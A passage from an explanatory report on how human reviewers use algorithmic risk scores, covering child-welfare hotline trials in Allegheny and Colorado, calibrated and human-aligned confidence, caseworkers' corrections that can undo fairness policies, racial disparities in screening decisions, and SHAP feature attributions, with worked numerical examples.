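Staff turnover could gradually remove the benefit of experience, because new screeners learn the job with a score already on the screen. Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners who had worked at the hotline since before the launch with those who started later. Given the same score and a similar report, the senior screeners investigated more often, while the junior screeners' decisions stayed closer to the score. But they found no evidence that the senior screeners compensated better for wrong scores. The junior screeners may have learned to read the records just as well, or the data may have been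 too limited to reveal a difference. The result weighs against the idea that only senior screeners could compensate for wrong scores.

### What staff do with a working score

The Allegheny fault shows how staff behaved when a score was wrong, but not whether having a score makes children safer. Grimon and Mills tested this in a randomised trial with 4,681 children, from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could consult a score after hearing the caller's account. They did not have to use it, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

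Children in families with an available score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, counted from 30 days after the report. That is about 0.03 fewer admissions per child, from an average of 0.17. The statistical evidence for this drop alone is moderate (p = 0.068). In the January 2025 version, Grimon and Mills had estimated the drop at 29 percent. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The trial was too small to detect even sizeable changes in removals, the outcome the score predicts.

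Teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate at any given score, not by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of those with high scores. Children whose reports they closed went on to suffer less harm than similar children in the control group, and investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited instead of 6 percent.

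The teams' notes suggest how this happened. With a score available, they more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" that relate the current report to the family's past. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in difficult cases, where the notes contained signs of uncertainty such as "unclear" or a question mark, and hardly changed in the others. Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams from piecing together a long history, so they could concentrate on what the caller had just reported. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have had some of this effect by reminding people to consider the history.

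Those teams had an advantage over Allegheny's staff because they knew the tool's inputs and knew that the current allegation was not among them. The tool lacked this important information in every case, and the team had just heard it read aloud. To judge when the score was wrong, they mostly had to ask whether the new report changed what the history suggested. The trial didn't compare teams that knew this with teams that didn't, so it can't show how much the knowledge contributed.

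Supervisors in Northampton County, by contrast, did move in the direction of the score, and outcomes improved there too. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals there over 14 months, with supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to a score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk, little change for the rest, and fewer later reports of maltreatment.

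Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) describe a third pattern in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, which studies a large county in the western United States. After December 2021, teams that met in the morning could see a score, but a technical limit prevented afternoon teams from seeing it. Comparing the two groups, they conclude that the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports and, when teams did act, more likely to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation. They found no such effect for high-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

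This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. The paper describes its method as difference-in-differences, which means subtracting the gap between morning and afternoon teams before the tool arrived from the gap afterwards. But according to its limitations section, unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent. The sessions probably differed in ways other than the score, and without the earlier figures nobody can tell how much of any difference the score caused.

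Teams consulted the score more over time, but it appeared to change less of what they did. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the teams may have absorbed its lessons or learned to disregard it, or that the model may have become less accurate, for instance because reporting habits changed after the Covid-19 pandemic. If the model had become less accurate, the teams would have been right to rely on it less, but they had no way to know which explanation was true.

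### Accuracy rates and confidence

A system can come with a stated accuracy rate, a confidence figure for each case, or a description of where it tends to fail. The accuracy rate is the easiest to provide. Research that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed in 2020 showed that people's reliance on a system varies with its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observe. But an average can only raise or lower reliance on all its recommendations alike. A reviewer who hears that a system is right 85 percent of the time has good reason to follow it by default, and will then follow more of its recommendations, both right and wrong.

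Confidence on each case comes closer to what the reviewer needs. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a system gives 1,000 children a 14 percent chance of removal, about 140 of them should later leave home. In symbols, where b is the displayed probability and Y = 1 means that the outcome happens,

P(Y = 1 | the system displays b) = b

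Calibration alone doesn't make a system informative. If 7 percent of children who appear in reports leave home, a system that displays 7 percent for every child is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the screener identify which children are more likely to leave.

The Colorado screen showed a probability in one corner as well as the score. The two give quite different impressions.

| Score | Displayed chance of removal within two years |
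|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.5% |
| 15 | 14% |
| 20 | 48% |

The step from 15 to 20 looks modest but more than triples the risk. The highest score is also the least certain forecast of the three. A child with a score of 1 is almost certain to stay at home, whereas for a child with a score of 20 the chance is close to even. A reviewer who reads a high score as a confident prediction is therefore mistaken. Workers knew that risk does not rise evenly with the score, but they seem to have discussed only the score and never the probability, according to Grimon and Mills.

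How risk is displayed can also influence decisions, even where the risk barely changes. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the screen showed each risk level in a colour from green to red. The researchers compared reports just below and just above each boundary between levels. Staff investigated reports just above the boundary between orange and red more often than those just below it. At the boundary between very low and low risk, they investigated reports just above it less often, and at the other boundaries the colour made no difference.

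No confidence display would have warned Allegheny's screeners about the false zeros. A model computes its confidence from its inputs, so it treats a family whose history is missing from the data like a family with no history, and can rate that family low-risk with high confidence. Confidence scores can also become unreliable as conditions change, so a system that was well calibrated on reports from 2014 may no longer be well calibrated years later. Confidence is most informative when the data are correct, conditions have changed little, and some cases are harder to predict than others.

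### Calibrated confidence that still misleads

Even a calibrated figure can mislead a sensible reviewer, because she has a view of her own. In an invented example, a hotline should investigate whenever the risk that a child will be removed from home is above 50 percent. The system gives 100 reports a 30 percent risk and another 100 a 45 percent risk. It is calibrated, because 30 children in the first group and 45 in the second are later removed. Before looking at the screen, the reviewer notes whether the call has worried her.

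| System displays | Reviewer's impression | Reports | Later removals | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Calm | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 30% | Worried | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 45% | Calm | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| 45% | Worried | 50 | 23 | 46% |

She should investigate only when she is worried and the system displays the lower figure, 30 percent. This counterintuitive situation can easily arise. Families at 45 percent have long files, which already contain most of what worries her about them. Families at 30 percent have thin files, so her worry comes from something the caller has just told her.

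A reviewer is unlikely to guess this rule. If she treats a higher figure as a stronger reason to act, as most people would, she can investigate the worrying reports at 30 percent only if she also investigates those at 45. She ends up with 50 unjustified investigations, 24 missed removals, or both. She could avoid this by applying the odds rule with the right ratio for each group, but nothing on the display indicates that the ratios differ.

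In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez call a system's confidence aligned with the reviewer's if the actual probability of the outcome never falls when either confidence rises. The table breaks this condition, since the risk among worrying reports drops from 60 to 46 percent as the displayed figure goes up. They prove that calibration does not guarantee alignment, but that calibrating the system's figures separately at each level of the reviewer's confidence does. This is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would ask for her impression first and then display 60 percent for a worrying report for which it currently displays 30.

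A later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), tested the idea on 703 people playing an online card game with help from an AI system. It varied how well the system's confidence was aligned with the players' own. Players tended to do better when the alignment was better, and adjusting the system's confidence figures to fit the players' confidence improved both alignment and results. But the right answer in a card game is known at once, while a hotline would have to collect screeners' impressions and wait two years for the outcomes before it could make the same adjustment. It would also need enough reports in every row of the table.

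Alignment also does not help a reviewer who gives her own evidence too much weight, as the fact-checkers did in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky.

### Describing where the model fails

A description of an AI system's failures tells reviewers which kinds of case need a second look. Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such descriptions with 225 people in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023). Participants worked with an AI system to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Telling them how the system behaved on particular groups of cases could make the joint decisions more accurate, both by helping people catch its failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was strong. A stated accuracy rate cannot do both, because it doesn't distinguish the cases where the system tends to fail from those where it is strong.

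The Colorado county gave its staff something similar before the trial, through examples of errors in both directions. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history would probably get a high score, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. A worker could recognise these situations from the call itself, without understanding statistics. Staff also seem to have remembered the examples, because supervisors who spoke to Grimon and Mills at the end of the trial correctly recalled that the tool only summarised history.

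Such a description covers only known failures. When the AFST went live, staff attended a three-hour session on how the model worked and how well it predicted, but nobody could have told them about the false zeros. If an organisation later discovers a fault, it has to tell reviewers which cases the fault affected and how far off the scores were, so that they can reconsider families whose reports they have already closed.

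## Corrections that undo the policy built into the system

A recommendation can look wrong because the organisation wanted something other than the most accurate choice in each case. For example, an organisation may favour the long-term unemployed when it allocates course places. A caseworker who does not know this may override the system and give a place to the applicant with the most to gain. One such correction does little damage to the policy, but over a year many of them can undo much of it, even if reviewers accept nine recommendations in ten.

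A hypothetical employment office has 100 course places and 200 applicants, half of whom have been out of work for more than a year. A course raises the chance of finding a job by 15 percentage points for these long-term unemployed applicants and by 20 points for the others. The office reserves 40 places for the long-term unemployed, which reduces the expected number of people who find jobs by two.

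| | Places, short spell | Places, long spell | Expected extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| With reserved places | 60 | 40 | 18 |
| After caseworkers make 10 swaps | 70 | 30 | 18.5 |
| After caseworkers make 40 swaps | 100 | 0 | 20 |

A policy only changes recommendations where it conflicts with the forecast, so a caseworker who looks for conflicts with the forecast will find exactly the recommendations the policy changed. After ten swaps, caseworkers have altered 20 of the 200 recommendations (ten offers and ten refusals), and a quarter of the reserved places are gone. If they had picked the ten swaps at random, the long-term unemployed would still have about 42 places.

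An organisation can reserve places by applying a quota after the system has made its forecasts. Developers can also build a policy into the forecasts by training the model with a penalty for results that differ too much between groups. A caseworker who sees a probability shifted by this penalty may decide that the model is bad at judging people like the applicant in front of her. An organisation may also accept that fewer people will find jobs this year because it expects people who return to work after a long absence to need less help later. A reviewer who considers only the chance of a job within three months will miss that later benefit.

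### Choosing a system without considering its reviewers

Economists call this kind of tension a principal-agent problem, a conflict that arises when one party acts on another's behalf. Tschiatschek and colleagues model an organisation that picks the algorithm with the highest total of a main goal and several weighted social statistics. They make two formal observations about how this total changes when reviewers make the final decision.

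If nothing limits the reviewers, they can by definition replace the recommended policy with any other, so the organisation has no control over the result. Few real reviewers have so much freedom. But even if reviewers may change only a fixed share of the recommendations, an organisation that ignores its reviewers when choosing an algorithm may choose the wrong one.

For example, an organisation tests two systems on 1,000 job seekers and lets caseworkers change up to 50 decisions. System A is right about 850 people and system B about 830, so A is more accurate on its own. But caseworkers can't detect A's mistakes from people's files or by talking to them. They can correct 50 of B's mistakes, because these involve foreign qualifications missing from the database, which a caseworker can discover by asking. After these corrections, B is right about 880 people and A is still right about 850.

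The reviewers in this example improve the result. The proof by Tschiatschek and colleagues has the same structure, with accuracy as the only aim and no social statistics. It shows that an organisation should consider its reviewers before choosing a system, but not that reviewers damage the organisation's values.

Tschiatschek and colleagues also suggest a cautious way to choose:

A* = arg max_A min_{π ∈ Π(A)} F(π)

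Π(A) contains every final policy that reviewers could produce when they work with algorithm A, and F is the organisation's total. The organisation finds the worst of these policies for each algorithm, then picks the algorithm whose worst policy has the highest total. In the example, the worst reviewers would overturn 50 correct recommendations, leaving A with 800 correct decisions and B with 780. The rule would choose A, which is the wrong system for these caseworkers. When accuracy is the only aim and reviewers may change any 50 decisions, the rule subtracts 50 from both systems' totals, so it can't change their order. It becomes useful only when the organisation knows enough about its reviewers to exclude some behaviour.

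### Simulated reviewers and Boston house prices

Tschiatschek and colleagues ran three simulations to show how much reviewers could change. They wanted data that others could easily check, but most public employment datasets contain no information about individuals. They used a well-known dataset on housing in 506 areas of Boston instead, and trained a model to predict whether an area's homes cost more than the median. They decided that two features should not influence the answer, the proportion of Black residents and the property-tax rate, and added a penalty for each:

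ρ = | (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄) dᵢ |

In this formula, n is the number of areas, xᵢ is the feature's value in area i, x̄ is its average across all areas, and dᵢ is 1 if the model classes area i as expensive and 0 if not. The penalty is zero when the feature's average in the areas classed as expensive equals x̄. The organisation in the simulations weighted the penalty for the Black residents feature at 0.5 and the one for the tax feature at 0.25.

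In the first simulation, the researchers looked for other weights that would have led to nearly the same decisions. A wide range of weights changed no more than 1 percent of decisions, or about five areas. They conclude that reviewers who change very few decisions can blur the values the organisation intended. But the result can also be read as reassuring, because if quite different weights lead to the same decision in 99 cases out of 100, the choice between them affects hardly anyone in these data.

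The second simulation replaced a growing number of randomly chosen recommendations with the correct answers from the dataset. On average over 1,000 runs, the decisions moved further from the organisation's fairness goals as the number of corrections grew. Tschiatschek and colleagues attribute this shift to bias in the data. Runs with the same number of corrections also gave widely different results. An expert who is right about every case she changes could therefore make the social statistics worse, and how much worse would depend on which cases she changed.

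For the third simulation, they divided the areas into two groups by the proportion of Black residents, as if a different office were responsible for each. They then compared three strategies on data not used to train the model.

| Strategy | Penalty, Black residents | Penalty, tax rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central policy for all areas | 6.65 | 3.40 | 0.45 |
| Each office replaces some recommendations with the correct answers | 7.99 | 3.56 | 0.55 |
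| Each office applies the organisation's goals to its own areas | 5.94 | 3.88 | 0.48 |

The table does not support Tschiatschek and colleagues' description of the central policy as the best trade-off. Offices that applied the goals locally had higher accuracy and a lower penalty for Black residents than the central policy, and did worse only on tax. With the weights of 0.5 and 0.25 from the first simulation, the penalties add up to about 4.2 for the central policy and 3.9 for these offices, where lower is better. However, the differences between the two strategies' penalties are only about as large as their standard errors, so chance could explain them.

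The central policy was also less accurate than a coin toss, which would be right about half the time because half of the areas lie above the median by definition. No organisation would want to protect such a system from its reviewers' corrections. The simulations also involved no people. Their "experts" copied answers from the dataset, whereas a real caseworker has to guess, chooses which cases to look at, and may care about the policy. The simulations show that accurate corrections can conflict with a fairness goal, but they can't show how often this happens or how serious it is at an employment office.

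### Two even-handed offices and an uneven total

Arithmetic alone is enough to establish the argument about separate offices, without the simulations. Many social goals concern the whole population, but each reviewer sees only part of it. In this invented example, an organisation wants women and men to have the same chance of getting a place on a course, and both of its offices follow that goal exactly.

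| | Women: places / applicants | Men: places / applicants | Rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 32 / 80 | 8 / 20 | 40% |
| South office | 12 / 20 | 48 / 80 | 60% |
| Both offices | 44 / 100 | 56 / 100 | – |

Neither office treats women and men differently, but men are 12 percentage points more likely to get a place overall because most of them apply to the south office, which has more places per applicant. No one could detect this gap from one office's records alone.

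Tschiatschek and colleagues propose showing reviewers running statistics on decisions across the whole organisation, with suggestions for how to take them into account. The suggestions matter as much as the statistics, because reviewers who see the same gap may each correct all of it. If men have 56 places and women have 44, moving six places from men to women would give each group 50. But if two offices see the gap and each moves six, women end up with 56 and men with 44. The organisation therefore has to tell each office how much of the adjustment to make.

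### Leaving group membership out of the prediction

Some organisations try to treat people equally by leaving race or gender out of the model. But the reviewer can often see a person's race or gender, and she can undo this policy without rejecting any recommendations.

Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, analyse a reviewer who wants to be accurate but overestimates the difference between two groups. In an example built on their formulas, she estimates test scores. Group A averages 76 points and group B 74, a gap of 2 points, but she believes the averages are 70 and 60, a gap of 10.

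A prediction that ignores the group is 75 for everyone. It tells her that people do better than she thought, so she raises all her estimates. But it contains no information about the difference between the groups, and the gap in her estimates stays at −10. A prediction that uses the group is 76 for members of A and 74 for members of B, and she moves each estimate towards the matching figure. If she gives the prediction a weight of k, the result is

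new gap = (1 − k) × believed gap + k × true gap

With a weight of 0.8, the new gap is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−2), or −3.6. The table gives the estimates in each situation, ignoring chance variation in the data behind the predictions.

| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer without a prediction | 70 | 60 | −10 | 10 |
| Reviewer with a prediction that ignores the group | 78 | 68 | −10 | 4 |
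| Reviewer with a prediction that uses the group | 74.8 | 71.2 | −3.6 | 2 |
| Prediction that ignores the group, applied automatically | 75 | 75 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction that uses the group, applied automatically | 76 | 74 | −2 | 0 |

An organisation that applies the predictions automatically has to choose between equal estimates and slightly more accurate ones. With this reviewer, it does not have to choose, because predictions that use group membership make her estimates both more equal and more accurate. If the organisation tested the blind model by itself, it would find no gap, but a 10-point gap would appear once the reviewer started using the model.

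The weight comes from the usual rule for combining a prior belief with data. If m is the number of past cases from each group, σ² the variance of individual scores, and τ² the variance that expresses how unsure the reviewer is about each group's average, then

k = mτ² / (σ² + mτ²)

With 16 past cases per group, a standard deviation of 10 points in individual scores, and an uncertainty (τ) of 5 points, the weight is 400/500, or 0.8. If a reviewer is certain of her views, τ² is close to zero and no prediction will change them.

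The result depends on what is wrong with her judgement. If she believes the groups are equal, a prediction that uses group membership would introduce a gap of −1.6 into her estimates. If she understands the difference but dislikes members of group B, better information about their scores may not change how she treats them. Gillis and colleagues also assume the past data are sound. They acknowledge that leaving out group membership may give more accurate predictions where the data exaggerate the difference.

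An experiment tested the idea on 1,241 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant estimated how well up to 12 people had done on a maths test, and earned more for accurate estimates. They saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average result of other test-takers, which stood in for an algorithm's prediction. Some participants saw the average for women and men together, and others saw only the average for the test-taker's own gender.

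The September 2023 version of the study reports preliminary results. Participants with mixed averages rated women lower than men overall, although the women had done better. Among participants with separate averages, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero.

This matches the model's prediction, but probably has a different cause. The model concerns people who are alike in everything except their group. When Gillis and colleagues compared women and men with the same mix of ages and education, participants given mixed averages already rated them about equally. Separate averages raised the women's ratings, bringing those ratings closer to the women's true results but widening the difference between women's and men's ratings. The participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to maths results for each gender, rather than to have thought less of women than of men with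 similar profiles. The experiment therefore supports the warning that a blind prediction can leave unequal decisions in place, but offers little support for the particular bias in the worked example.

### Corrections that narrowed a racial gap

The AFST is a real system that does not use race, but its reviewers can see race. Evidence from it counts against the fear that reviewers will undo fair treatment. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared hotline staff's decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. Under that policy, staff would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. They actually investigated 61.8 and 52.8 percent, a gap of 9 points.

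Staff departed from this policy in both directions for both groups. Of all Black children, about 22 percent had reports that staff closed but the policy would have investigated, and about 13 percent had reports that staff investigated but the policy would have closed. For white children, the figures were about 18 and 20 percent. (The article prints 29.5 percent for the last figure, but its own totals imply 19.5.) The algorithm produces a larger gap between the groups at a cutoff of 15 than at almost any other cutoff between 10 and 20, but staff decisions had a smaller gap than the algorithm at all of them.

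Most of this does not seem deliberate. Cheng and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 and showed them the figures. Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record of contact with public services and too low if they had little. In one case the researchers observed, the score was 20 and the family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. The screener wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing. If Black families have more contact with public services, correcting for such records narrows the racial gap even when the screener never considers race.

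Five screeners did consider race, because they believed that people report Black families too readily and that the tool's data reflect this. They were in effect applying their own policy. The interviews took place three years after the decisions covered by the statistics, and by then the county had replaced the first version of the tool, so the interviews suggest explanations for the smaller gap but cannot confirm them.

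The county then sent the researchers data with corrected ID numbers for each child and more reliable flags for families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with this data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| Gap between Black and white children, in percentage points | Original analysis | Repeated analysis |
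|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Score alone, with a cutoff of 15 | 20 | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 9 | 7.1 |

The main finding held, but another result changed direction. In the original analysis, the score alone was right 51.0 percent of the time and staff 46.5 percent. In the repeated analysis, staff were right 50.4 percent of the time and the score alone 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. These figures count a decision as right or wrong based on later removals and new reports, which depend partly on whether the county investigated. Staff were also often trying to judge something else.

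These findings are compatible with Tschiatschek and colleagues' argument. In their simulations, corrections remove a fairness policy that is built into the algorithm, whereas in Allegheny the racial gap would have been larger if screeners had simply followed the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post by the researchers, gives reducing racial bias as one big reason the county adopted the tool. A screener who departed from a score could therefore be serving the county's policy. To judge whether corrections work against an organisation's aims, one has to know which of those aims are already built into the recommendation.

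### Comparing the tool with what came before

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) examined whether introducing the AFST had changed the racial gap. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool. The study covers 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, all of which staff could choose to close.

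Before the tool launched in August 2016, staff investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children but no Black children. The gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap started at 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1. These figures measure the tool's effect only if nothing else changed the gap at the same time. Rittenhouse and colleagues found similar trends for both groups before the launch, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

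Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65 percent. Investigation was the default for most of these reports. Staff had previously closed a larger share of high-scoring reports about white children than about Black children, and the default gave them less discretion to do so. The gap stayed smaller in this group, but across all reports it fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then grew again.

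The gap in removals from home within three months of a report also fell by 1.7 points, or nearly half, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Investigators don't see the score, so the gap probably fell because staff sent them to a different mix of families. Closed reports that were followed by a removal within six months also became less common, by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children.

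A smaller gap may not be fairer if one group faces more danger than the other, so Rittenhouse and colleagues compared children with the same likelihood of later maltreatment, using placement in foster care within six months as a stand-in. By this measure, the gap fell from 8.8–10.4 percent to 6.2–7.2 percent. Foster care is an imperfect stand-in because the agency's own decisions affect it, but the result suggests that the earlier gap did not simply reflect differences in danger.

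Cheng and colleagues credit staff with reducing the gap, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the tool. Both can be right, because they compare the same practice with different alternatives. In an invented example with 100 reports for each group, 40 of the reports about Black children and 20 of those about white children have high scores.

| | Black children: investigations | White children: investigations | Gap |
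|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool: 70% of high-scoring reports about Black children and 50% about white children; 40% and 35% of the rest | 52 | 38 | 14 |
| Score alone: every high-scoring report and no others | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Staff with a default for high scores: 80% of high-scoring reports for both groups; 40% and 35% of the rest | 56 | 44 | 12 |

Staff have made the gap narrower than the score alone would, and the default has made it narrower than it was under earlier practice. The Cheng team found the same order in both of its analyses, with the smallest gap when staff used the tool. It found a smaller drop from earlier practice than Rittenhouse and colleagues did, only 0.7 points in the repeated analysis, but it counted children instead of reports and had only 19 months of data from before the tool.

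Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. This objection is fair when judging whether the county should have introduced the AFST, but weaker when measuring what reviewers' corrections contribute, because that requires a comparison with uncorrected decisions.

The study also shows a limit of Gillis and colleagues' model. The AFST does not use race, so in their model a reviewer's belief about the difference between groups would persist, and so would the gap between otherwise similar people. In Allegheny that gap narrowed, most of all where the county had set a default, which can change what staff do without changing what they believe.

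### The direction differs from place to place

In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that giving workers access to a score reduced the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. They suggest that workers had been comparing the Black children in this group with a stereotype, and that the score led them to compare these children with others at low risk instead. But only about 4 percent of the children in contact with that county's agency were Black, so the finding is based on few cases.

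Bail decisions offer a counterexample. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's study, in which judges' departures from an algorithm's recommendations put Black defendants at a greater disadvantage relative to white defendants than the recommendations alone would have. The racial gap was also larger than before the judges had an algorithm. Eiermann warns in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that most studies of how such tools affect officials' decisions cover a single jurisdiction and may not apply elsewhere. An organisation can't assume that its reviewers will behave like Allegheny's screeners, so it would need to compare the gap in its own recommendations with the gap in its final decisions.

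### Showing reviewers where the policy applies

Caseworkers at the office with 40 reserved places would benefit most from knowing which recommendations the policy has changed. The organisation could find these by running its rule once with the reserved places and once without them. The results would differ for 80 of the 200 applicants, the 40 who gained a place and the 40 who lost one. If the screen marked these recommendations, a caseworker would know that a conflict with the forecast was not an error.

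She could also make better corrections. If an applicant with a reserved place tells her that he has just found work, she is right to act on that private information and withdraw the offer. A caseworker who doesn't know about the policy would then give the place to the applicant with the highest forecast gain, who has probably been out of work for only a short time. One who knows would keep to the policy and give it to another long-term unemployed applicant. But the marks would also show a caseworker who opposes the policy exactly which recommendations to change.

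Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest giving reviewers examples of cases where the organisation would want them to depart from the recommendation. They also suggest inferring a reviewer's values from her decisions and comparing them with the organisation's. Their first simulation shows why inferring values may be difficult. If a wide range of weights leads to almost the same decisions, an analyst can't infer the weights from the decisions. A reviewer who seems to reject the policy may only have seen unusual cases, so the analyst would have to ask for her reasons.

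### When a reviewer should resist the policy

A reviewer may fully understand the policy and still think it is wrong. Tschiatschek and colleagues take the organisation's values as given, so their formula treats a caseworker who strips out a fairness rule the same as one who refuses to apply a discriminatory rule, because both lower the organisation's total. If an employment office stopped funding courses for people who care for relatives because they drop out more often, a caseworker who kept offering them places would count as a source of error.

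Organisations have good reasons to leave reviewers some room to resist the policy. It may break the law. It may also lack approval from anyone with the authority to set it, for instance if a developer chose the weights because the organisation never stated its priorities. A reviewer may also be the first to see a harm that the organisation did not foresee. In each case, requiring her to follow the recommendation would remove one of the main reasons for having a person make the decision.

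But being closer to the case does not give a reviewer more authority to set policy. When an elected body has chosen the goals, staff who substitute their own are replacing a democratic decision with expert judgement, a conflict that Tschiatschek and colleagues recognise. Reviewers also disagree with one another, so an applicant's chances could depend on which caseworker opens the file. The five Allegheny screeners who took biased reporting into account shared one of the county's aims, but each had to guess how large the bias was. Cheng and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law applies to these investigations, which may limit how far a screener can use race even to correct for bias.

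Open resistance is much easier to defend than silent resistance. If a caseworker records that she disagrees with the policy, the organisation can tell her objection apart from a correction based on new facts, and someone with authority to change the policy can consider it. If she enters a false reason or quietly gives the place to someone else, the carers on her list may benefit, but the rule stays in force for everyone else. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend that when a reviewer often departs from recommendations, organisations examine why. That would help get objections to the policy considered if the organisation is willing to find fault with the policy and not only with the reviewer.

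None of these studies tested whether telling reviewers the goals or the running totals changes their corrections. Gillis and colleagues varied only what the prediction contained. Cheng and colleagues showed staff statistics on the racial gap, but used them to prompt discussion and did not measure later decisions. The Allegheny default changed decisions by making one choice harder, so it gives little evidence of what staff would do with more information.

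A direct test would assign whole offices at random, because colleagues would share what they learned. Some offices would receive the goals, some would receive the goals with running totals and instructions for using them, and some would receive none of these. The organisation would have to measure both the jobs applicants found and the number of reserved places that went to the long-term unemployed, since one could improve while the other got worse. It would also need to record caseworkers' reasons for their corrections, to distinguish those who reject the policy from those who have not understood it.

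## What explanations of a recommendation tell the reviewer and what they leave out

A caseworker who keeps disagreeing with a system may need to know about its policy or its target. She usually gets an explanation of each score, most often a feature attribution, which shows how much each input moved that score. This is too narrow to settle her questions about the policy or the target.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

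A hypothetical hotline model estimates the chance that a child will have to leave home within two years. Its only inputs are the number of earlier reports, whether a parent has a jail record, and the child's age. The average estimate across all families is 7 percent, but the estimate is 30 percent for one family with six earlier reports, a father with a jail record, and a 12-year-old child. A feature attribution has to divide this 23-percentage-point difference among the three inputs.

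The effect of one input depends on the others. The table shows the model's average estimate for families that share some of this family's characteristics.

| Characteristics in common with this family | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Earlier reports | 19% |
| Jail record | 13% |
| Age | 4% |
| Earlier reports and jail record | 34% |
| Earlier reports and age | 13% |
| Jail record and age | 9% |
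| All three | 30% |

If the earlier reports are counted first, they add 12 points, raising the estimate from 7 to 19. If they are counted after the jail record, they add 21 points, raising it from 13 to 34. The SHAP method averages what each input adds over every possible order.

| Order | Earlier reports | Jail record | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, jail, age | +12 | +15 | −4 |
| Reports, age, jail | +12 | +17 | −6 |
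| Jail, reports, age | +21 | +6 | −4 |
| Jail, age, reports | +21 | +6 | −4 |
| Age, reports, jail | +9 | +17 | −3 |
| Age, jail, reports | +21 | +5 | −3 |
| Average | +16 | +11 | −4 |

The screener sees only the last row. The general rule, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, can be written as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ g(S ∪ {i}) − g(S) ]

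Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, m is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of the other inputs. The term g(S) is the average estimate when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, this is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if it contains one. When a model has many inputs, there are too many orders to try, so the software uses a sample of them.

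Reviewers can easily misuse these figures. Suppose the screener knows that all six reports came from a spiteful neighbour and wants to disregard them. If she subtracts 16 from 30, she gets 14 percent. But the average estimate for families with the same jail record and age is 9 percent, because earlier reports raise the estimate more when there is also a jail record. Neither figure is the model's estimate for a family with no earlier reports. She would have to set the number of earlier reports to zero and run the model again to get that.

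### Three kinds of explanation and the five questions

A feature attribution partly shows what the system used. If a caller says that the mother is drinking heavily, the screener can see that drinking is not among the three inputs. But a real system may have hundreds of inputs and display only the few with the largest contributions. A fact that is not on the screen may be missing from the data or may have had little effect on this score.

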